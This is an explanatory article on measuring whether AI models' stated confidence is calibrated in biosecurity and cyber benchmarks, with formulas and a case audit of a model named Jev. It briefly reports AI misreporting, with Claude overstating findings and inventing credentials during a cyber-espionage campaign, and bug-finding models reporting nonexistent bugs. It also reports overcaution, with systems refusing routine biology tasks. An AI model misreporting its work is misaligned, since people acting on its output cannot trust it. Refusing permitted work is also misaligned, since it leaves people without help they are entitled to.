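# Testing whether AI models' confidence can be trusted in dangerous-capability domains

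## What a confidence audit asks and how it measures the answer

A confidence audit tests whether an AI model is right as often as its confidence implies. Confidence is the probability the model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. The auditor asks the model questions with known answers, records each answer and its confidence, marks the answer right or wrong, and compares the model's confidence with how often it was right. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives at 60%, and so on. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the forecasting literature of the 1970s and 1980s. Machine-learning researchers took it up again after a 2017 paper showed that deep neural networks are systematically overconfident.

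The comparison matters particularly in dangerous-capability domains, fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber where a model's skill could help someone cause serious harm. In September 2026, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave a commercial model named Jev 6,020 multiple-choice questions from such fields (*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*). Jev is unusual because it writes no text and instead returns a probability for each listed option in a single pass. The questions came from two public sources, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers knowledge that could assist misuse, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. Neither tests whether the model can judge if a request is dangerous, so the audit does not test Jev as a safety filter. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also warn that results from one closed model do not carry over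 even to other models of its type.

### Who relies on the result

Evaluators use a model's confidence as evidence of how much help it could give. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on the testing of a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. More than a dozen specialists had tried to get help from the model with catastrophic biological and chemical weapons. They reported several weaknesses, including poor confidence calibration, since the model gave speculative predictions with the same assurance as established protocol steps. Anthropic drew on this exercise when it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons of these kinds. The specialists judged calibration by how the answers read to them, and an audit can quantify that kind of impression. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's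 verdict on a later model, has since objected that the company's risk assessment relies largely on subjective evidence.

People who act on a model's answers also rely on its confidence, though they often have to infer it from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed lay participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to give their own answer, they chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. Longer explanations raised their trust without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are old by now, but the problem lies as much with the readers as with the models.

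Software needs a model's confidence as a number. A program might accept any answer at or above a set confidence and hold back the rest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists what the program can do with the answers it holds back: pass them to a stronger model, decline to answer, ask for human review, or spend more computation. Any error in the confidence figures carries over into every such rule.

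### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's confidence. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and states 0.6 confidence in every answer is accurate but badly calibrated, because 0.6 confidence implies 40 errors and the model made 10.

Conversely, a model can be perfectly calibrated but lack discrimination, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. This happens if a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check because they are all the same.

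A model can discriminate perfectly between its right and wrong answers and still be terribly calibrated. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, with 0.99 confidence in every right answer and 0.95 in every wrong one. A threshold of 0.97 would catch every error, but a user who took the confidence figures at face value would expect about three errors instead of the actual fifty.

Real models can also rank differently on accuracy than on measures that account for confidence. In RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 200 cases, models rate their confidence and can answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of 16 models, while Claude Fable 5 led on the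 confidence-weighted score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a similar difference in their own benchmark of 200 private questions and 15 models, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the one they name as best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, have the same calibration score to three decimals.

### The measures

For $n$ answers, let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model returns a probability for every option, as Jev does, $p_i$ is the top probability. All the formulas below use the example of a model that gives ten answers, each with confidence 0.9, and gets seven right.

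**The signed gap** is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

In the small case, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Recent generative models are mostly overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, a gap of 0.09. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, a gap of roughly 0.16.

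The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is easy to interpret, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. If a model gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.5, and is right on 70% of each half, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. The gap is zero, even though both confidence levels are off by 0.2.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** prevents that cancellation by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averaging the absolute gap in each:

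$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\overline{p}_b - \overline{y}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\overline{p}_b$ is their mean confidence and $\overline{y}_b$ is their accuracy. The ten answers at 0.9 all fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.2, the same as the gap. The model with two halves also has an ECE of 0.2, although its gap was zero.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an auditor has to report the signed gap beside it. ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap, and the difference between them shows how much error runs in the opposite direction from the gap. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports a gap of 10.1 percentage points and an ECE of 0.108 for Claude Sonnet 5 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. If both figures come from the same answers, nearly all of the model's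 miscalibration there is overconfidence.

Berta and colleagues describe ECE as biased upwards and dependent on the choice of bins. The upward bias comes from small samples. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 0.75 confidence cannot score zero, because it can't get exactly 7.5 of them right. Binning can also lower ECE, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. This is one way a low pooled score (computed over all subjects together) can hide poor calibration in one category. So a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between audits that used different bins means little.

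**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. In the small case, each of the seven right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.25. Because the differences are squared, one wrong answer here adds as much to the total as 81 right answers at the same confidence.

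The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. The algebra is short. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The second is uncertainty that honest reporting cannot remove. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the terms are 0.04 and 0.21, which add up to the 0.25 above. If the model had reported 0.7 each time, it would have scored 0.21.

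That second term makes Brier scores easy to misinterpret when comparing models. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 0.25 confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline. Five of their 15 models did worse. But the calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 also does worse, at 0.21, though it is clearly more useful than the guessing model. A score worse than the baseline therefore doesn't prove bad calibration, but a score well above 0.25 does, because $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 on the same benchmark, well above that limit.

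**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half a point, which matters whenever a model repeats the same few round numbers. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers at 0.9 are all tied, so their AUROC is 0.5. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' default explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60,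 so much of the information about likely errors in the probabilities did not reach those readers.

**The confident-error rate** is the share of wrong answers among those at or above a set confidence, here 0.9:

$$P(y = 0 \mid p \ge 0.9)$$

In the small case, 3 in 10 confident answers are wrong. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares single out this rate as directly interpretable for a system that uses a model's predictions, because software that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold never acts on the others. Jev's rate was 3.9% on the biology questions of WMDP (848 confident answers) and 7.5% on the cyber questions (550 confident answers). Both rates are below 10%, but the model could still be overconfident. If most of the confident answers had a confidence of 0.99, a calibrated model would get only about 1% of those wrong.

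**The reliability diagram** plots each bin used to compute ECE as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The small case is a single point at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7. Michael and colleagues put answers given at exactly 100% confidence in their own bin, to keep claims of certainty separate from other high-confidence answers.

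The table applies the measures to the small case and to the three imaginary models described earlier.

| Answers | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Confident-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 right, always 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 90 of 100 right, always 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.5 | no confident answers |
| 50 of 100 right, always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | no confident answers |
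| 50 of 100 right, 0.99 if right and 0.95 if wrong | 0.50 | +0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 50% |

The overconfident model in the first row and the perfectly calibrated one in the third have the same Brier score. Across all 6,020 questions, Jev had an accuracy of 67.3%, an ECE of 0.034, a Brier score of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.820. A calibrated model with the same accuracy that gave every answer the same confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.22, so Jev's probabilities separated its better answers from its worse ones.

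### Why a confident error can help or harm

In radiology a confident error is bad for everyone concerned. In a dangerous-capability domain it depends on who receives it.

The person receiving a model's answers is sometimes an attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, but the group still broke into a handful of its targets. Such errors slow a skilled team down, and they probably do more to stop someone who cannot check the model's claims.

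People who cannot check a model's answer are also the most exposed to harm. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where users know least, though one cautioned that this might partly reflect how hard it is to notice errors outside one's own field. An amateur who follows a confident but wrong instruction while working with a hazardous material may fail, which protects the public, or may have an accident. A student with no bad intentions runs the same risk of an accident. These possible outcomes are an inference from how people read model answers, and a calibration score cannot show whether failure or an accident is more likely.

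Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, complained that models asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, and that, unlike good human researchers, they don't indicate how confident they are. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* describes Cloudflare's remedy, a second model used only to try to disprove each finding. Bourzikas said Mythos Preview was an improvement because its findings came with working demonstrations.

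An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a model is. If the evaluator can't check the model's answers, confident nonsense may pass for expertise and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A model can also look more knowledgeable simply because it is more willing to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers. A test that counted only right answers would show a gain in knowledge, although the newer model's net accuracy score was slightly lower.

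Good calibration therefore does not, by itself, show that a model is safe. If poor calibration is part of what keeps a model from being useful to a weapons team, fixing it makes the model more trustworthy for legitimate scientists but also removes a limitation for everyone else, including that team. Underconfidence is not a safeguard either. The imaginary model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.6 would seem unsure to an evaluator, but a misuser who learned to ignore the hedging would still get nine right answers in ten.

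## Choosing the questions and how many are needed

Few auditors write their own questions about dangerous subjects, because good questions need specialists and a leaked set of openly hazardous ones would help attackers. Auditors mostly use questions from public benchmarks built for other purposes, so they need to know what each benchmark measures and which of its faults could be mistaken for bad calibration.

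### The main question sets

WMDP is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. The biology questions follow the steps of developing a weapon, from the first idea to testing. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

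The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a guide in the UK government's public library of ready-to-run tests. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber.

Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a model, so a high score does not count as success. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar warning about its chemistry scores and adds that the questions don't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

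The Jev audit also used WMDP-Bio-Robust, an 811-item set described in the audit as a paraphrased variant of the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology texts, introduced a different set with nearly the same name, "WMDP-Bio Robust", which has 868 items filtered from the original questions. Because the two are easy to confuse, an auditor who uses either set should say how it was made.

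Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* lists eight subtasks, which range from 33 to 600 questions. LitQA2 and SuppQA cover research papers and their supplements, FigQA and TableQA cover figures and tables, and DbQA covers biological databases. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and SeqQA and CloningScenarios cover DNA and protein sequences. Some of these questions depend on one particular paper or database entry, so a model that can't look it up has to guess. Such questions are poor tests of research skill, but they test calibration rather well because a model that is guessing should give every option a similar probability.

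*LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, most with open answers, and adds subjects such as patents and clinical trials. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the original (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026).

The Virology Capabilities Test is even harder for people. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. Epoch AI considers the test substantially more informative than the other two. It also suits a calibration audit because it shows how confident a model is on questions that even specialists usually get wrong.

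Newer cyber evaluations tend to use tasks instead of questions. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and a program checks the result. An auditor can compare the model's stated confidence with its success on each task, but there may be few tasks. The coding section of UK AISI's public catalogue, *Evals*, includes sandboxed suites with only 26 and 48 samples.

All these sets test knowledge or skill. To test whether a model recognises dangerous requests, an evaluator has to mix harmless requests with harmful ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* does this with 61 routine biology tasks and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Many of the combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as red-team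 tasks.

### The Jev audit

TypeSafe AI markets its model Jev partly on its calibration. The company says it trains Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and tells customers to set thresholds for when their software acts alone and when it asks for review. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, a shop's program sends Jev a customer's transactions and last message, asks whether the customer wants a refund, and proceeds if Jev answers yes with more than, say, 85% confidence.

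Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used Jev differently, asking it questions without a case file to assess, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training. On 19 and 20 September 2026, they queried one version with all 3,668 WMDP questions, the 811 paraphrases, and 1,541 questions from six LAB-Bench subtasks. They left out FigQA and TableQA, presumably because those questions involve images.

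The main run and a set of reordered questions together took 19,060 calls and cost $0.57, compared with an estimated $421 for a leading generative model that reasons briefly before each answer. Few auditors of generative models could repeat thousands of questions as readily.

The audit reports substantial limitations. Jev is closed and exposes no random seed, so nobody can reproduce the run exactly. The audit did not check the benchmarks' answer keys, and it could not rule out that Jev had seen the questions in training. Several of the high-confidence groups contain fewer than 25 answers. An AI coding assistant, Claude, wrote the analysis scripts, and an internal review found and corrected statistical errors in an earlier version. However, TypeSafe provided access but had no role in the analysis, and the decision records are public, so anyone can recompute the results.

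The total of 6,020 also overstates the variety of the questions. The 811 paraphrases restate questions already in the biology set, and a model that gets one version wrong is likely to get the other wrong.

### Answer format and difficulty

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, and an auditor can read off the model's probability for each option. But a model can often find the right option without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* gave three models the answer options of the WMDP biology questions without the questions. Blind guessing would score 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, while independent random guessing would produce about 20 such cases. Some of this may be real knowledge, since a biologist could also spot the only true statement among four. But much of it is probably picking up on cues in the options,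 and confidence based on those cues won't help a user who asks the same question without the options.

Removing those 405 questions leaves the filtered set of 868. An unfiltered model in the same study scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the filter removes questions that models find easy.

Open answers are closer to real use but harder to mark. Some questions, such as those about designing DNA primers, have many valid answers, and Laurent and colleagues wrote programs to check those. For other tasks, another language model acts as judge, as Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* notes, and the judge's mistakes become mistakes in the audit. A model may also hedge by listing several possibilities, which makes it unclear which one its confidence refers to, so for the protocol questions Laurent and colleagues instruct the model to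 name a single error. Some multiple-choice questions also cannot be converted to open ones. The *Deep Ignorance* team had to exclude 197 of the WMDP biology questions when it removed the options from the prompt.

Laurent and colleagues changed more than the format, so open answers may not account for all of the drop of 26 to 46 points. The drop still shows why calibration on multiple choice may not carry over to open answers. If accuracy falls by 30 points and confidence falls by only 10, a model that was well calibrated becomes overconfident by 20 points.

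Chance levels matter when questions have different numbers of options. The questions in the Jev audit had between 2 and 10. An accuracy of 60% is barely better than guessing with two options and impressive with ten. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares therefore report a chance-adjusted accuracy next to the ordinary one:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, which is $1/n$ for a question with $n$ options. Lift is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% gives a lift of 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

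Confidence needs no such correction, but the top probability on a question with $n$ options can never be lower than $1/n$. A confidence of 0.5 is therefore a blind guess when there are two options and a definite preference when there are ten. With four options, confidence starts at 0.25, so the two lowest of ten equal-width bins are always empty.

The questions should also vary in difficulty. If a model gets 98% of 500 questions right, any conclusion about its wrong answers rests on only ten errors. If the questions are all far too hard, nearly all its confidence figures should be close to the minimum, and the audit tests only whether the model reports low confidence when it is guessing. WMDP's biology questions are now fairly easy. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models scored between 78% and 86% on them. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial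 encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) made WMDP-Bio and other old benchmarks harder by asking questions in pairs and adding answer options, and the scores of more capable models fell predictably. This takes less work than writing new questions, but it changes the task as well as the difficulty.

### Wrong labels and contamination

A wrong label is an error in the answer key. It does the most damage at high confidence, which is where an audit in a dangerous domain needs to be most reliable. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels on four-option questions are wrong, and that each wrong label falls at random on one of the three incorrect options. A model whose true chance of being right is $q$ will then appear to be right at the rate

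$$q(1-e) + \frac{(1-q)\,e}{3} = q - \frac{e\,(4q-1)}{3}$$

At $q = 0.25$ the second term is zero, so wrong labels make no difference. At $q = 0.99$, with 5% of the labels wrong, the apparent accuracy is 94%, so a perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.99 would seem to make six times as many confident errors as it does. Jev's confident-error rates on WMDP's biology and cyber questions are low enough that wrong labels could explain a good part of them, but nobody has measured how many of the labels are wrong.

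Specialists should re-check the questions on which the model was confident but marked wrong, along with a random sample of those it was marked correct on, without knowing which are which. If they checked only the questions marked wrong, their corrections could raise the model's score but never lower it.

Contamination means that a model met the test questions during training. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so most current models could have trained on it. Memorised answers are usually both confident and right, so they add well-calibrated answers at the top of the confidence scale and improve the model's measured calibration. Its confidence on new questions may be much less reliable. Paraphrasing the questions helps if the model memorised their wording, but not if it learned the underlying facts from the benchmark. Private questions are safer, and LAB-Bench kept back a small part of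 its questions for this reason, as Inspect Evals explains.

### Refusals and abstentions

A generative model may refuse to answer questions that sound dangerous, and how the auditor scores those refusals can greatly change the result. For example, a model might refuse 30 of 100 questions, answer the other 70 at 0.9 confidence, and get 56 of those right. If the auditor leaves out the refusals, accuracy is 80% and the model is overconfident by 0.10. If the auditor counts each refusal as a wrong answer with zero confidence, the gap falls to 0.07, because a wrong answer at zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. If the model also gave 0.9 confidence with its refusals, and the auditor counts them as wrong answers at that confidence, the gap rises to 0.34.

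An auditor should report the first figure together with the refusal rate. The figure covers only the questions the model answered, and these are unlikely to be a representative sample, since refusals probably cluster on the most hazardous-sounding questions. Two models that refuse different questions have in effect taken different tests, so an auditor should compare them on the questions both answered.

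How much refusals matter depends on the model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, about eight and seven questions, which hardly affects the score. LatchBio observed one system refusing 74% of routine tasks. At that rate, evaluators could learn very little about the full question set from the quarter that was answered. Jev can't refuse, since it always returns a probability for each option. Evaluators can also avoid refusals with some generative models by reading the probability of each option directly instead of asking for a written answer.

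LAB-Bench includes an "Insufficient information" option for models to choose when they don't know the answer. The Inspect Evals version therefore reports three figures. If a model picks that option on 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, its accuracy is 45%, its precision (accuracy on the questions it attempted) is 75%, and its coverage (the share it attempted) is 60%. Calibration should be reported with precision and coverage, because it concerns the attempted questions.

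Letting a model decline to answer makes its calibration look better if it declines questions on which it would have been overconfident. It also makes the test fairer, since an honest expert would often decline to guess. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares built their LAB-Bench questions from the right answer and the wrong alternatives, and do not mention an option to decline. Jev could express doubt only by spreading its probability across the answers, so its results are not comparable with those of models that could decline.

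### The noise floor

The noise floor is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show from sampling error alone. An auditor can calculate it before asking the model any questions.

Consider a bin of $n$ answers, all with confidence $p$. If the model is calibrated, each answer is right with probability $p$, and the share of right answers varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

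$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $n$ is not too small, the gap between that share and $p$ approximately follows a normal distribution, whose average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

ECE is the weighted average of these gaps. If $N$ answers fill $B$ bins equally, each bin holds $N/B$ of them, and the noise floor is

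$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}}$$

Four-option questions can fill about eight of the ten bins. Setting $p = 0.5$ in every bin gives the largest possible floor, since $p(1-p)$ peaks there. SuppQA's 82 questions leave about ten per bin, for a floor of about 0.12. The 1,987 cyber questions leave about 248 per bin, for a floor of about 0.025. An ECE of 0.10 would therefore be unremarkable on SuppQA but clear evidence of miscalibration on the cyber questions. The table applies the same formula, with eight bins and $p = 0.5$, to every set in the Jev audit.

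| Question set | Questions | Options | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 4 | 0.032 |
| WMDP-Bio-Robust | 811 | 4 | 0.040 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 4 | 0.056 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 4 | 0.025 |
| CloningScenarios | 32 | 4–8 | 0.20 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4–7 | 0.11 |
| SeqQA | 600 | 2–5 | 0.046 |
| DbQA | 520 | 4 | 0.049 |
| LitQA2 | 199 | 2–10 | 0.080 |
| SuppQA | 82 | 4–8 | 0.12 |
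| All | 6,020 | 2–10 | 0.015 |

These are planning figures, and the real floor is usually lower. On WMDP-Bio, Jev gave two-thirds of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or above, where $p(1-p)$ is small. If those averaged 0.97 and the rest were spread evenly over the lower bins, the floor would be about 0.02 instead of 0.032. After the model has answered the questions, simulation gives a more accurate floor. The auditor keeps the model's confidence figures, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using the model's confidence as the probability that it is right, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The average simulated ECE is the noise floor, and a model whose measured ECE exceeds 95% of the simulated values is probably miscalibrated.

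Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE overcorrects when the model really is miscalibrated, because chance then sometimes makes a real gap look smaller. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting. Their alternative to binning, V-ECE, underestimates calibration error on average, while binned ECE tends to overestimate it, so reporting both gives a rough range.

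The formula also shows how many questions to collect. With eight bins and $p = 0.5$, lowering the floor to 0.05 takes about 510 questions, 0.02 takes about 3,200, and 0.01 takes about 12,700. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions. These numbers apply to each category the auditor wants to report separately, so a total of 6,000 questions is plenty for a single verdict but too few for precise verdicts on ten categories. If a category has to stay small, the signed gap is the better measure because it has no upward bias and its margin of error with 82 questions is at most about 0.11 either way.

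All of this assumes the questions are independent. Laurent and colleagues produced the 400 sequence questions in LABBench2 from 20 templates, each with 20 variants. If a model tends to get all of a template's variants right or all of them wrong, the set provides less information than 400 independent questions would, and in the extreme case not much more than 20 would.

### Intervals and multiple comparisons

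Every figure in an audit needs an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. The textbook interval for a proportion fails when errors are rare, as one hopes they are among confident answers. A model with no errors in 30 confident answers would get an interval of exactly zero to zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed proportion $\hat{p}$ among $n$ answers, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

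$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With no errors in 30 answers, the interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 11%, so the result is still compatible with one error in nine. In a more extreme case, the Jev audit reports a confident-error rate of 50% on CloningScenarios, but this is based on one error in two answers, so the interval runs from 9% to 91%.

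ECE and AUROC are not simple proportions, so Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used the bootstrap to calculate their confidence intervals. They drew a new set of questions of the same size at random from their own results, with replacement, and recomputed the measure. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the values as the interval. For ECE, this interval tends to sit too high, because resampling adds more chance variation to a measure that chance already inflates. Where questions share a template or a source, the auditor should resample whole groups.

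Comparing many pairs of categories can produce false findings. Ten question sets make 45 pairs, and even if the model were equally reliable on all of them, tests at the usual 5% level would report about two differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and treats the first $k$ differences as significant. In the Jev audit, the difference between the confident-error rates on biology and cyber had a p-value of 0.005 before correction and 0.014 after it, so it remained significant. Detecting it took hundreds of confident answers in each category. With a tenth as many, the same difference would have been smaller than its standard error.

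## Getting a confidence figure from the model

Jev returns probabilities with every answer, but most generative models return only text, so the auditor must choose a source for the confidence figure. It can be the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, a percentage the model states when asked, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a field the vendor adds to the response. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and poorly by another, and asks evaluators to say which one they tested.

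### Probabilities of answer tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, an auditor can read the probabilities of the letters A to D where the answer begins and rescale them to sum to 1. For a written answer of $T$ tokens, a common score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

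$$\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

The root stops long answers from scoring low merely because they have more token probabilities to multiply. The auditor needs the model's weights or an interface that returns token probabilities, which vendors of closed models often restrict.

The probability a model assigns to its answer estimates how likely it was to produce that wording, which can differ from the chance that the answer is right. If a model knows a fact but could phrase it in two equally natural ways, each phrasing may get a probability of only about 0.5. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) describes a method that avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of "True" as the confidence figure.

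Token scores also depend heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how five small open models' token scores for the same answers changed with the prompt. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In nearly every combination of model and question set, this change of prompt turned the scores from underconfident to overconfident. It also changed how the scores ranked the answers, raising AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, between the two token-score results. When a model scores its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probabilities after the prompt that produced those answers.

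### A percentage stated in words

The auditor can ask the model to state, as a percentage, the chance that its answer is right. Any model that writes text can do this, so the method needs no special access and adds almost nothing to the cost. But the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may reflect a learned style of communication, as Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

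Models often round their confidence figures. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 answered 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

Because models round their confidence figures, a small change in the threshold for "confident" can matter a lot. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave 90 in 36% of its responses, so its confident-error rate could be very different if "confident" means above 90 rather than at least 90. A coarser scale helps a little. In every model Dai and Wang tested, confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100, after allowing for accuracy, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small.

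An auditor who can see token probabilities can avoid most of the rounding. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin its confidence with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, such as 0.95 for 9, and the confidence is the average of these midpoints weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model puts 60% on 9 and 40% on 7, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, while the printed number would probably start with 0.9.

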